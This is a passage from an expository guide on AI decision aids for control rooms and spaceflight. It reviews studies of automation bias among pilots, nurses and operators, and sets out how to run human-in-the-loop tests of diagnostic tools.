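- The valve failed, but the procedure software kept working. The model predicts harm when the automation itself breaks down or gives wrong advice.
- The awareness measure asked which readings mattered, not what their values were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators themselves reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased, and the study gave this little weight.
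- The study had eight crews per condition, perhaps too few to detect a real difference.
- Nobody measured performance when everything was working, so the study could not show a trade between the two situations.

The objection about numbers has some merit. If eight crews each work under two conditions, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when the average difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. Smaller effects could easily have gone unnoticed.

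The first objection matters most to a buyer because it separates two kinds of event. The tool is meant for plant faults that occur while it is working properly, and for those the nuclear study gives some reassurance that more automation need not harm a trained crew. The study did not test the rarer case in which a plant fault occurs and the tool is broken or gives a wrong answer.

Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts go beyond one experiment. Their presentation *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) lists studies going back to 1997, many of them in a research simulator at Halden in Norway. In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex plants differ in kind from simple laboratory tasks and are essentially unpredictable, so researchers should base design principles on observations in realistic settings. If they are right, it would be unreliable to generalize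 from the 18 experiments to control rooms, or from one nuclear study to other plants.

Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked realistic studies with professionals, and they say the question remains open. The debate between the two camps has since shifted to what should count as an automation failure. In an experiment by Tao (2021) on nuclear emergency procedures, highly automated procedures led to good performance and lower workload but also lower situation awareness, which tends to support the meta-analysis.

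Until someone tests professional crews with a tool that fails, the cautious approach is to let operators choose the action whenever they have enough time, and to give them regular practice in doing so. When they don't have enough time, the possible harm if the tool later breaks down is no reason to leave them a job they cannot finish.

### When mission control is minutes away

In spaceflight, distance can change who decides. Controllers on the ground do most of the diagnosis for the International Space Station because they can talk to the crew almost instantly. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) gives a round-trip communication delay of up to 40 minutes between Mars and Earth.

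The cabin leak described earlier, with a reserve time of about 67 minutes, shows the effect of this delay. If controllers needed 15 minutes to work on the problem, their answer would reach the crew after 55 minutes. The crew would have 12 minutes left, and under the space station's rule they would stop searching for the leak when ten remained. The newest readings behind the advice would also be 40 minutes old. For a problem like this, controllers can prepare procedures in advance and analyse the event afterwards, but the crew and their software have to make the decisions.

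NASA has tested parts of this arrangement. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes simulated missions in a mock-up of a deep-space habitat that included routine work, equipment failures and medical emergencies. Communication delays were 1.2 to 5 seconds for the Moon, 50 seconds for a near-Earth asteroid and 300 seconds for Mars. Crews and controllers first worked as space station crews and controllers do now, and then with planning and fault-management software, new displays and new rules for talking across the delay.

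Workload generally rose with the delay for both crews and controllers. The new set-up reduced workload and made coordination easier. Because the software, the displays and the communication rules changed together, the experiment can't show how much the software contributed. Frank's account gives no effect sizes, and lower workload doesn't show that crews diagnosed more faults correctly.

A second test took place on the space station itself. For seven months, astronauts managed a water-quality analyser and a set of non-critical laptops without the usual help from the ground. Their software monitored 22 data items from the analyser, could detect 70 faults and planned future activities around ten constraints. The crews used it 22 times. The astronauts and software together managed the analyser successfully 88% of the time.

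This evidence comes from trained people in orbit, which is rare, but it concerns slow work on equipment that could wait. A failure rate of about one in eight might be tolerable for a water analyser if the crew can try again, but not for the response to a leak. The figure combines the astronauts' performance with the software's, so it does not show which needs improving.

Another pair of demonstrations moved the functions one at a time. A single command from the ground, and later from an astronaut, started a procedure that powered up an experiment rack. The software issued 59 commands and monitored 236 data items, work that normally takes three flight controllers, but controllers on the ground still decided when to start the procedure. NASA then began extending the demonstration so that astronauts would make that decision too. Moving authority in this order lets engineers check whether the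 software carries out procedures reliably before anyone depends on it far from Earth.

NASA's plans for Gateway, a small station near the Moon, required it to run for up to 21 days without crew or contact with the ground. Frank's team built software for a similar empty habitat. The software could respond to 159 faults and updated its plan every five minutes, or sooner after a fault. It ran eight scenarios in simulation. The team's fault model for the Orion capsule covers about 5,000 faults, but detecting a listed fault is easier than deciding safely what to do about it.

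Astronauts may not want to give software that much authority. Anderson sent a survey to 123 people with relevant backgrounds, and 25 answered, most of whom had flown in space or taken part in simulated missions. None favoured fully autonomous decisions. They preferred software that assists under human supervision, and they considered it essential that an override always be available.

These preferences come from a fifth of the people invited, and they don't show which arrangement would work best in an emergency. They also don't settle the timing. A crew member asleep in another module may need several minutes to wake up, reach a display and understand the problem. In a fast pressure loss, that person could use an override only if earlier safing had kept the cabin habitable for long enough.

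## What happens when the tool is wrong

An override helps only if the person using it notices that the software is wrong, and often people don't. In several experiments, people whose aid gave a wrong answer did worse than people with no aid, even when they had evidence against the answer available to them.

### Four errors

An operator can go wrong with a tool in at least four ways. The examples here concern a cooling loop that is losing pressure.

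| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | The tool reports a bad pressure sensor, so the operator ignores a real leak |
| Missing what the tool did not flag | The tool reports nothing, and the operator does not notice the falling pressure |
| Rejecting right advice | The tool reports a leak, but the operator assumes it is another false alarm |
| Narrowing the search | The tool suggests a leaking pump seal, and the operator inspects every seal but never considers an open drain valve |

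Researchers call it a *commission error* when an operator follows wrong advice, and an *omission error* when an operator misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. Both are forms of automation bias. Rejecting correct advice is *under-reliance*. A wrong suggestion can also narrow the search for the fault, even when the operator checks the suggestion and rejects it, because the tool has already determined where the search starts.

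A crew that has learned to distrust the tool will follow wrong advice less often but may also reject right advice more often.

### The break-even point

A tool can improve average performance and still do serious harm in the cases it gets wrong. In this illustration, operators diagnose 80% of faults correctly on their own, 97% when the tool's advice is right and 30% when it is wrong. If the tool is right 90% of the time, their overall success rate is

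0.90 × 97% + 0.10 × 30% = 90.3%

People using the tool succeed about ten percentage points more often than people working alone. But in the one case in ten where the tool is wrong, their success rate falls from 80% to 30%.

| Tool's accuracy | Operators' success with the tool | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | +16 points |
| 90% | 90% | +10 points |
| 75% | 80% | None |
| 60% | 70% | −10 points |

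The accuracy at which the tool stops helping is

break-even = (alone − with wrong advice) / (with right advice − with wrong advice)

which here is (80 − 30) / (97 − 30), or about 75%.

This formula counts every wrong diagnosis as equally harmful. Over 1,000 faults, the 90% tool prevents 153 wrong diagnoses and causes 50 new ones. If the new errors are more than about three times as harmful as the ones it prevents, the tool does more harm than good. That could happen if the tool is wrong mostly on unusual faults and those faults are also the most dangerous.

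A tool's average accuracy can also hide poor performance on novel faults. Suppose one fault in 15 is novel, and the tool is right about 95% of familiar faults but only 20% of novel ones. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, but operators using it would succeed on only 43% of novel faults. Their success rate without the tool would probably also be below 80% on these faults, but even at 50% they would do better without it.

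### Wrong advice to pilots

In an early study of how a computer's suggestion changes a person's search for a solution, Layton, Smith and McCoy asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather (*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, 1994). Ten pilots sketched routes on a map, and the computer calculated the time and fuel. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that stayed within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both functions and saw a suggested route as soon as each case began. All three groups could open the same weather data.

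On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the software automatically suggested a poor route. It treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed flying east between two severe thunderstorms that might grow and merge. One of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, as did three of those who could ask for a suggestion and four of those who got one automatically. With groups this small, the difference between one and four could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30 by Fisher's exact test).

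The evidence is stronger in a case where the suggested route was reasonable. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with route-finding software chose its route, but only two of the 10 who sketched their own chose the same one. Most of the other eight stayed farther from the storm. To draw the next leg, the pilots who sketched had to zoom in on the point where the route turned, which showed them how close it came to the forecast storm. The pilots with the software mostly judged its route on a map of the whole country.

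Nine of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the poor San Antonio route also examined a route on another side of the storms, more than in either of the other groups. Several plotted the western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the computer's suggestion without considering how the storms beside that route might develop. One of them later told the researchers he preferred the western route. Because of this behavior, Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a label to guide a designer.

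The software also prevented errors. In another case, four of the ten sketching pilots chose a route with headwinds that took about eight minutes longer, and three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map. Nineteen of the 20 pilots with route-finding software took the faster route.

Icing leaves a pilot little time to compare options. Ice can stall the wing or the tailplane, and the two recoveries are roughly opposite. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches each. Nine had no aid, nine had a *status display* that showed where the ice was, and nine had a *command display* that also showed what to do.

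Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no display. The drop in performance was greatest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, add that the pilots' errors came mostly from following the display even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Groups of nine are too small to measure the drop precisely, but the participants were pilots doing a task they knew. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, reports the same pattern in air traffic conflict detection, where people were more accurate with a correct aid than with no aid, and made more errors when the aid was wrong.

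### Opening the right readings and missing the error

These results do not show whether people failed to look at the contradictory evidence or looked and missed it. Manzey and colleagues tested this by recording every reading people opened. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with nine possible faults in the oxygen and nitrogen supplies. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then stayed visible for ten seconds.

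Fourteen students worked without an aid. The others had an aid that gave only a diagnosis, a diagnosis with a list of actions, or a diagnosis followed by automatic repair once they approved it. The researchers warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and misdiagnosed the next one.

| Group | Correct while the aid was right | Wrong on the final fault |
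|---|---|---|
| No aid | About 91% | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis only | About 100% | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | About 100% | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and automatic repair | About 100% | 5 of 14 |

Students with an aid were right about 98% of the time across all 19 faults. Reporting only this average would have shown a clear success and left out that 18 of 42 people followed the wrong diagnosis.

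Of those 18, only 7 had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on each reading once the figures stopped matching the diagnosis, whereas those who missed it did not slow down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students were looking at the readings without taking them in.

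The researchers investigated this in a second experiment with 88 students. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. The results suggested that people may follow wrong advice because they check too little, look at a contradictory reading without registering it, or notice the contradiction and discount it. An investigator can detect only the first of these from a log of opened screens, so even a complete log does not prove that an operator understood the evidence.

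### Misleading predictions about patients

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which was on hospital monitoring. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient on a scale of about ten points. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

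Participants saw each patient's vital signs, laboratory results and background. Some cases included nothing else, while in others an algorithm added a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, notes highlighting the relevant data, or both. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the prediction appeared as a solid red bar.

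Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. The notes alone helped less and did less harm.

Morey and colleagues' article does not define the score behind these percentages. They cannot be shares of patients misjudged, because nobody can get more than 100% of cases wrong. A loss above 100% is possible, however, with any score that can fall below zero. Suppose the score were average concern for emergency patients minus average concern for stable ones:

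| | Concern for emergency patients | Concern for stable patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Misleading prediction | 5.0 | 5.6 | −0.6 |

In this invented example, the score has fallen by 120%, from 3.0 to −0.6, so participants are now more worried about non-emergency patients than about emergency patients. Morey and colleagues report an actual reversal of this kind, in which participants given misleading predictions consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

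Many of these cases were easy for participants without AI but hard for the algorithm. The wrong predictions cancelled out the human advantage where it was most needed, even though these complementary strengths might have been expected to make a team better than either alone. Further analysis suggested that people could not reliably tell when the algorithm was wrong, not that they had stopped trying or deliberately left the decision to it.

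The reported gains and losses are for the two extremes of the algorithm's performance. They aren't enough to determine whether it would help or harm overall, because that depends on how often a hospital would encounter each extreme. Nearly all the participants were students, and the twelve licensed nurses were too few to show whether professionals resist misleading predictions better, although the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience.

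Patient monitoring resembles equipment monitoring in that someone watches many changing measurements for a rare event, and a tool reduces them to a single warning. An operator who sees "12% chance of a leak" could stop worrying about falling pressure, just as a nurse who sees a low risk estimate might stop worrying about a rising heart rate.

But an operator usually has more ways to catch the error. Because plants obey physical laws, operators can make independent checks, such as comparing the flow into a tank with the flow out. They can also test a diagnosis by closing a valve or sending someone to look, whereas participants in this study judged fixed records and could not order another test. Control-room crews also work together and follow written procedures.

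Equipment faults are also harder to diagnose because each has many possible causes, so even an operator who correctly rejects the tool's answer may not find the right one. Wrong advice can probably still make operators perform worse than they would with no advice, as it did for pilots and the students running the life-support system. The size of the loss has to be measured separately for each tool and each group of operators.

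### Why people follow wrong advice

**Checking takes time and rarely finds an error.** If a check takes one minute and the tool is wrong once in 50 diagnoses, an operator spends 50 minutes checking for each error found. Manzey and colleagues found that even students told to check skipped more steps when checking took more work. The students completed about 98% of the necessary steps for faults that took two readings to verify, but 91% for the most complex faults, which also required them to operate the system and watch its response. Students with automatic repair skipped the most steps on these complex faults, mainly the extra operations.

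**A good record makes checking seem unnecessary.** Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, whose meta-analysis appeared earlier, note that people sometimes rely too much on automation because it has worked well for a long time before its first failure. The record may also be weaker evidence than it seems. After eighteen correct diagnoses in a row, the true error rate could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. If those faults were all familiar, the record provides almost no evidence of how well the tool diagnoses novel ones.

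**An operator who adopts the tool's answer is no longer an independent source of evidence.** Suppose a fault has two possible causes, an operator working alone is right 80% of the time, a tool is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If each reaches a conclusion separately, they agree in 74% of cases, and the shared answer is right in 97% of those cases. The crew can then spend its time on further checks in the 26% where they disagree. If the operator adopts the tool's answer, they always agree, but the answer is right only 90% of the time. The same applies to a colleague who looks at the tool's answer before giving a second opinion.

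Some designs give the operator no independent role. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who diagnosed equipment faults with an expert system. The program did the reasoning, and the technicians were supposed to take the measurements it requested and enter the results. This worked badly when instructions were vague, someone had made a mistake, or a fault fell outside the program's rules. The technicians then had to use their own knowledge to redirect the diagnosis, which is difficult for someone who has only been collecting data.

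### Over-reliance and under-reliance together

A remedy should make people better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. In the earlier illustration, operators using a 90% accurate tool succeeded 90.3% of the time. If training raised their success with wrong advice from 30% to 60%, their overall success rate would rise to 93.3%. But if the training also made them reject more right advice, and their success with it fell from 97% to 92%, the overall rate would be 88.8%, lower than before the training.

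Under-reliance is a problem with very accurate tools. With a 99% accurate tool, the operators in the illustration would be right 96% of the time, less often than if they always followed it. In Rieger and Manzey's luggage-screening experiments, described in the previous section, people using an aid also mostly did worse than the aid alone. Always following the tool would still be reckless if the 1% of cases it gets wrong included the most dangerous faults.

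### Meeting failures in training

Some evidence supports having operators practice with wrong diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues review two 2008 experiments by Bahner and colleagues, which also used a simulated life-support system. The share of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis was 21% in one experiment and 75% in the other. People who had never seen the aid fail, in training or elsewhere, were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly.

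In an experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues gave only some participants a wrong diagnosis at the start, then compared the two groups after either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses. They concluded that a failure had a stronger effect than a run of good advice. This helps explain why the verbal warning in their first experiment was too weak. Students in that experiment had heard that the aid could fail, but it never failed during practice.

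More checking is only part of the solution, because 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had already checked everything necessary. Training should also have people practice explaining what a contradictory reading means. It should include correct advice that looks surprising, or trainees may learn to reject anything unexpected. These experiments tested students within days of their training, so they cannot show how long the effect would last in a licensed crew.

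### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

If operators note a likely cause before they see the tool's answer, their judgement stays independent of the tool, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look further. Rieger and Manzey's results support having operators judge first under time pressure, as does the clinical experiment reported by HospiMedica. Neither study involved a crew handling a plant whose condition was changing.

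The drawback is that people may defend an answer once they have recorded it. A designer could ask for two possible causes instead of one. This might make it easier for people to change their minds, but it would need its own test.

### Showing the raw data beside the advice

Showing operators more information is probably the most common remedy, but the evidence for it is poor if that only means putting more data on the screen. Participants in Morey and colleagues' study already had the vital signs in front of them. The pilots in all of Layton and colleagues' groups could open the same weather maps, and most of the students misled by Manzey and colleagues' aid had opened the right readings.

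Giving people a task that requires them to use the data may work better. Sketching each leg of a route made pilots look closely at the storm, but also made the fastest route harder to find. In a control room, a tool could prompt the operator to enter the trend in a key reading before accepting a diagnosis. Critiquing, described earlier, also makes the operator do some of the reasoning.

Alternatively, an aid can describe the condition and leave the action to the operator. Sarter and Schroeder recommend such status displays over command displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Manzey and colleagues found no such advantage. Their diagnosis-only aid misled 6 of 14 students, compared with 5 of 14 for the aid that also carried out the repair, but the groups were too small to reveal a modest difference.

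In an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), students did better with more automation. Those whose aid acted automatically unless they vetoed it spent more time checking its diagnoses, and coped better after it failed completely, than those whose aid only recommended actions. But the veto design also gave them a fixed period for checking, while the other students were under more time pressure. Manzey and colleagues consider the result hard to interpret because of this difference and because the students improved a great deal with practice. The result may show that protected time for checking helps, whatever the degree of automation.

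### Withholding advice when the evidence is weak

A tool could withhold its diagnosis when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a 90% accurate tool is only 60% accurate in the 20% of cases with the weakest evidence, and 97.5% accurate in the rest. With its advice, operators in the earlier illustration would get 70% of the weak-evidence cases right. If the tool withheld its advice in those cases and operators still got their usual 80% right alone, their overall success rate would rise from 90.3% to about 92.3%.

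Layton and colleagues propose something similar for flight planning, where software could suppress a route that passes too close to a developing storm. They also suggest showing the best route on each side of the storm, so that pilots have to compare them. Pilots might still fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one. Layton and colleagues proposed both ideas in response to their results and did not test either.

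The calculation depends on two assumptions that may fail in a plant. The first is that operators still get 80% right without the tool. They may not once they have become used to it, especially if the withheld cases are also the hardest for people. The second is that the tool correctly identifies the cases it diagnoses poorly, which a confidence figure alone cannot do for novel faults. When the tool withholds a diagnosis, the screen should show that the readings are abnormal and the cause is unknown.

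## Testing operators and tool together

Only a test with people at the controls can show how a tool affects diagnosis and recovery in a particular control room. In a *human-in-the-loop experiment*, people run a simulated or real system with and without the tool. These experiments follow tests of the algorithm alone because simulator time with a trained crew is expensive.

### Choose the comparison

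Experiments should compare the tool with current practice. Most operators already have alarms, procedures and colleagues to help them, and if the comparison group has to work without these, the results will overstate how much the tool helps.

The formaldehyde-plant experiment discussed earlier did this well. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) divided 92 people into four groups and gave each group one more aid than the group before.

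| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | Paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

The fair test of the AI is to compare group 4 with group 3, because comparing group 4 with group 1 would have mixed the effect of the AI with that of the coloured alarms. The coloured alarms mattered to participants. When asked to rate the help they got in telling alarm priorities apart in the first scenario, group 1 gave an average of 2.8 and group 2 gave 4.4.

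Testers should also record how the tool performs alone on the same scenarios. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people with AI did better than people without it, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. This shortfall was typical in tasks that involved making a decision. Where people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both.

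The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about recent AI models, and few resembled control-room work. The three-way comparison is still useful. If crews do better with the tool than without it, but worse than the tool alone, they are probably rejecting good advice, and a better display or more training may help more than a better algorithm.

### Choose scenarios the tool gets wrong

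A test needs scenarios in which the tool is right, wrong, silent and unsure. For a cooling loop that is losing pressure through a leak, they might look like this:

| State of the tool | What it reports | What testers should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Right | A leak | Whether operators act sooner than without the tool |
| Wrong | A faulty pressure sensor | Whether they still find the leak |
| Silent | Nothing | Whether they notice the falling pressure |
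| Unsure | A leak or a faulty sensor, equally likely | Whether they choose a check that separates the two |

Some runs should contain no fault at all, and in one of these the tool should raise a false alarm.

The tool should rarely give wrong advice during tests, because if it is wrong in half the test scenarios, operators will soon distrust it more than they would at work. One solution is to give each crew a run of correct diagnoses and then a single wrong one, at a different point for each crew so that crews cannot tell each other when to expect it.

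The Ohio State University group behind the nursing experiment in the previous section calls its method *Joint Activity Testing*. It has two minimum requirements. Testers must measure people and the algorithm working together, and they must use difficult cases that span strong, mediocre and poor performance by the algorithm. For a diagnostic tool, this could work as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on a large set of recorded or simulated faults, and rank the faults by how close its output comes to the truth.
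2. Pick cases from the whole range, including the most misleading.
3. Have some people handle each case with the tool and others handle it without.
4. Plot people's performance against the algorithm's, case by case, with one line for each condition.

If the line for people with the tool stays high where the algorithm does badly, those people are catching its errors. If their line drops below the line for people without the tool, the point where the two cross shows how good the algorithm has to be before it helps. In the nursing experiment, averaging over all ten cases would have hidden the harm that misleading predictions caused.

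This method depends on knowing where the algorithm fails. To include a novel fault, testers have to withhold a whole type of fault from the tool's training, as they do when testing the algorithm alone.

### Recruit and train people like the real crew

Students can help find confusing screens, but claims about licensed operators must be tested with licensed operators. The operators should work in their usual crews, since a colleague may catch an error that a person working alone would miss. Crew members influence one another, so eight crews of four provide eight independent results, not 32.

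If every crew works both with and without the tool, half should start with it and half without, because crews improve with practice. The two sessions need different sets of faults of similar difficulty, and half the crews should get each set with the tool, so that neither condition always gets the easier one. In the formaldehyde experiment, everyone did the three scenarios in the same order, from easiest to hardest. That was fair to all four groups, but nobody can tell whether later results reflect harder faults, more practice or fatigue.

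Both groups need enough training to use their own equipment well. Participants at the formaldehyde plant had 30 to 45 minutes on the process and procedures after a five-minute video. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) lists the errors observed. Several people with the AI tool did not notice its suggestion at first, and some skipped crucial steps in it. Others tried to follow the AI and the on-screen procedure together, thought the two conflicted and stopped using the AI. With so little training, the test cannot show whether the display caused these errors or an hour of practice would have prevented some of them.

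A pilot test catches problems that are easier to fix. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. The researchers had already changed the shutdown button's colour once after a similar slip. Average performance measures would not have revealed the cause, so someone should watch every session and take notes.

### Choose the measures

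No single measure is enough, because each can improve while something else gets worse.

| Measure | How testers obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | Compare the operator's stated cause with the simulated fault | A lucky guess counts as much as sound reasoning |
| Time to recovery | Simulator log | People who never recover have no recovery time |
| Safety limits crossed | Simulator log | Often too rare to compare groups |
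| NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | Operators rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance | A low score may mean that they stopped checking |
| Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) | Operators rate their own awareness on ten scales | People cannot rate what they failed to notice |
| Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) | Testers freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask about the plant | Interrupts the work and depends on memory |
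| Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) | Testers ask questions while the operator works with the screens visible | Adds work, and a question can give a hint |
| Trust scale | Operators rate statements about the tool | High trust in a bad tool is harmful |
| Eye and heart data | Eye-tracking glasses, a smartwatch | Light, movement and speech also affect them |

Average recovery time can mislead if testers count only the crews that succeeded. Suppose 10 of 20 crews recover the plant with a tool, taking four minutes on average, and 15 of 20 recover it without the tool, taking five. The average favours the tool even though five fewer crews recovered the plant with it. Testers should report the share of crews that recovered the plant within the time margin, and then the recovery times.

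Recording how close the plant came to a limit gives more information than recording only whether it crossed the limit. If tank pressure must stay above 96,800 pascals, a crew whose tank falls to 96,900 and one whose tank never falls below 99,000 both pass, but the first crew comes close to an accident.

SART has a flaw in its formula as well as in its reliance on self-assessment:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

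Demand is how unstable, complex and variable the situation seems, and supply is how much attention the operator has available. If an operator rates understanding at 15, demand at 12 and supply at 18, the total is 15 − 12 + 18 = 21. If a tool makes the job feel simpler and demand falls to 8, the total rises to 25, although the operator understands the plant no better. Testers should therefore report the three parts separately.

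SAGAT and SPAM test what operators know instead of what they think they know. SAGAT suits a simulator that testers can pause, while testers can use SPAM without stopping the plant. With SPAM, they usually also time the answers, since an operator who knows where to look answers faster. A question such as "Which alarm should you check first?" may remind a struggling operator to look at the alarms, so everyone in the experiment must get the same questions at the same points.

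Studies that use a trust questionnaire should also measure behaviour. The most useful measures are how often operators accept the tool's advice when it is correct and how often they accept it when it is incorrect. A crew that accepts 95% of correct advice and 60% of incorrect advice may report more trust than a crew that accepts 90% and 20%, but the second crew uses the tool better.

Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also react to the brightness of what a person is looking at. Pulse rises with stress, and also when a person stands up. Eye trackers record where people looked, and logs record which readings they opened, but neither shows what they understood. Physiological measures can help explain a difference in performance but are poor evidence of safety by themselves.

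### Analyse each kind of scenario separately

An average over all scenarios depends on how many of each kind the testers happened to include. In this invented example, the tool helps when it is right, helps slightly when it is unsure, and does harm otherwise.

| State of the tool | Share of faults in service | Success without the tool | Success with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 85% | 80% | 95% |
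| Wrong | 5% | 70% | 40% |
| Silent | 4% | 65% | 45% |
| Unsure | 6% | 60% | 65% |

Average success falls from 69% to 61% with the tool if the test contains equal numbers of each kind of fault, but rises from 78% to 88% if each kind is weighted by how often it occurs in service. Both comparisons are correct, but neither shows that operators do much worse with the tool on the 9% of faults where it is wrong or silent. Testers should therefore report the results for each kind in full, alongside the weighted average, and explain where the weights came from, because the weights for a new tool are mostly guesses.

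Before seeing any results, testers should also write down their main measure and which direction counts as better, so that they cannot pick out a chance result afterwards.

### What small samples cannot show

Trained crews are scarce, so many tests are small. If n people use a tool and none makes a harmful error, the highest true error rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

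upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| People or crews tested, with no harmful error | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If a supplier reports that 12 operators used the tool without a harmful error, the share of all operators who would make one could still be as high as about 22%. Having each of the 12 handle five faults produces 60 results, but these may not be independent, because a person who misunderstands the display may do so all five times. The upper bound therefore lies somewhere between 22% and the 5% that 60 independent results would give.

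Small samples also make differences between groups hard to detect. If half of operators fail without the tool, a trial with about 24 people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the tool cuts the failure rate to about 15%. A tool that cut it to 35% would be well worth having, but the trial would usually find no significant difference. Such a trial can miss harm in the same way, so a non-significant result is not evidence that a tool is safe. Testers should report the range of effects consistent with their data.

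A small test can still reveal a serious problem. If two of eight crews follow a wrong diagnosis past a safety limit, the developers have something to fix, even though the true rate of such errors remains very uncertain.

### Daphne in the laboratory and in HERA

Daphne-AT, the life-support assistant described earlier, is one of the few tools that researchers have tested with both students and professionals. In the laboratory test reported in *Results From First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, 2022), participants worked in a virtual 3D model of NASA's HERA habitat. Each participant had one session with Daphne and one without, and each session had five anomalies to resolve.

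The 12 participants were graduate students. With Daphne, they resolved more anomalies in less time and had a lower workload. Their total SART score did not change significantly, although two of its parts, demand on attention and understanding, improved.

Texas A&M Engineering reports that, by contrast, Daphne had no significant effect on how long professionals took to resolve anomalies in HERA, where eight crews of four, including NASA engineers and pilots, spent 45 days each. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* describes the procedure on the first of these missions, in late 2021. Each person handled six anomalies individually, three with Daphne. The crew then handled six more complex ones together, again with Daphne for half.

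After that first mission, the researchers announced that all results so far showed significant improvements in performance, workload and situation awareness. The improvement in time did not hold across the eight crews, so a buyer should be wary of results from only one crew.

Daniel Selva, who led the research, attributes part of the difference to training and experience. He also points out that the team had a limited number of anomalies to present, and that the professionals had more time with Daphne and more chances to resolve different anomalies.

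If experts were already fast, Daphne could save them little time, but it might still help them with a fault they had never seen. More practice with Daphne should have made the tool more useful, so it cannot explain the result by itself. Practice with the anomalies is a more plausible explanation. A crew member who had resolved a fault with Daphne's help could recognise a similar one later without it, which would shrink the difference between the two conditions. The test would then have underestimated Daphne's value for unfamiliar faults, which matter most on a long mission.

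Chance could also account for the result. The published account gives no range for the effect on time, and a study of eight crews could easily miss a moderate benefit. The students also used a virtual habitat, while the crews used a real one. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give experienced crews faults they had never seen and check whether any benefit shrank as the mission went on. They would also have to report how many anomalies the crews resolved correctly, because a tool can improve accuracy without saving time.

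*Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* (Josan, 2024) uses a standard questionnaire to compare trust in the two settings.

| Setting | Average trust score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, working alone | 30.67 | 2.83 |
| HERA, working alone | 25.95 | 3.03 |
| HERA, working as a crew | 30.60 | 3.14 |

The difference between the two groups working alone is 4.7 points, with a standard error of about 4.1. It could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that experts trust the tool less than students do. These scores come from 16 people in HERA, half the number in the university's account, so they may cover only some of the crews.

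### Performance at the formaldehyde plant

Abbas and colleagues compared the two formaldehyde-plant groups that had on-screen procedures, one of which also had AI recommendations. They report 47 participants in total, but group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48.

| Measure | Group with AI, compared with on-screen procedures alone |
|---|---|
| Reaction, response and recovery times | Shorter |
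| Alarms, and plant displays opened | Fewer |
| Whether the plant recovered, and the consequences | Nearly the same |
| Overall performance grade | Lower |
| Workload ratings | Lower |
| Situation awareness scores | Lower |

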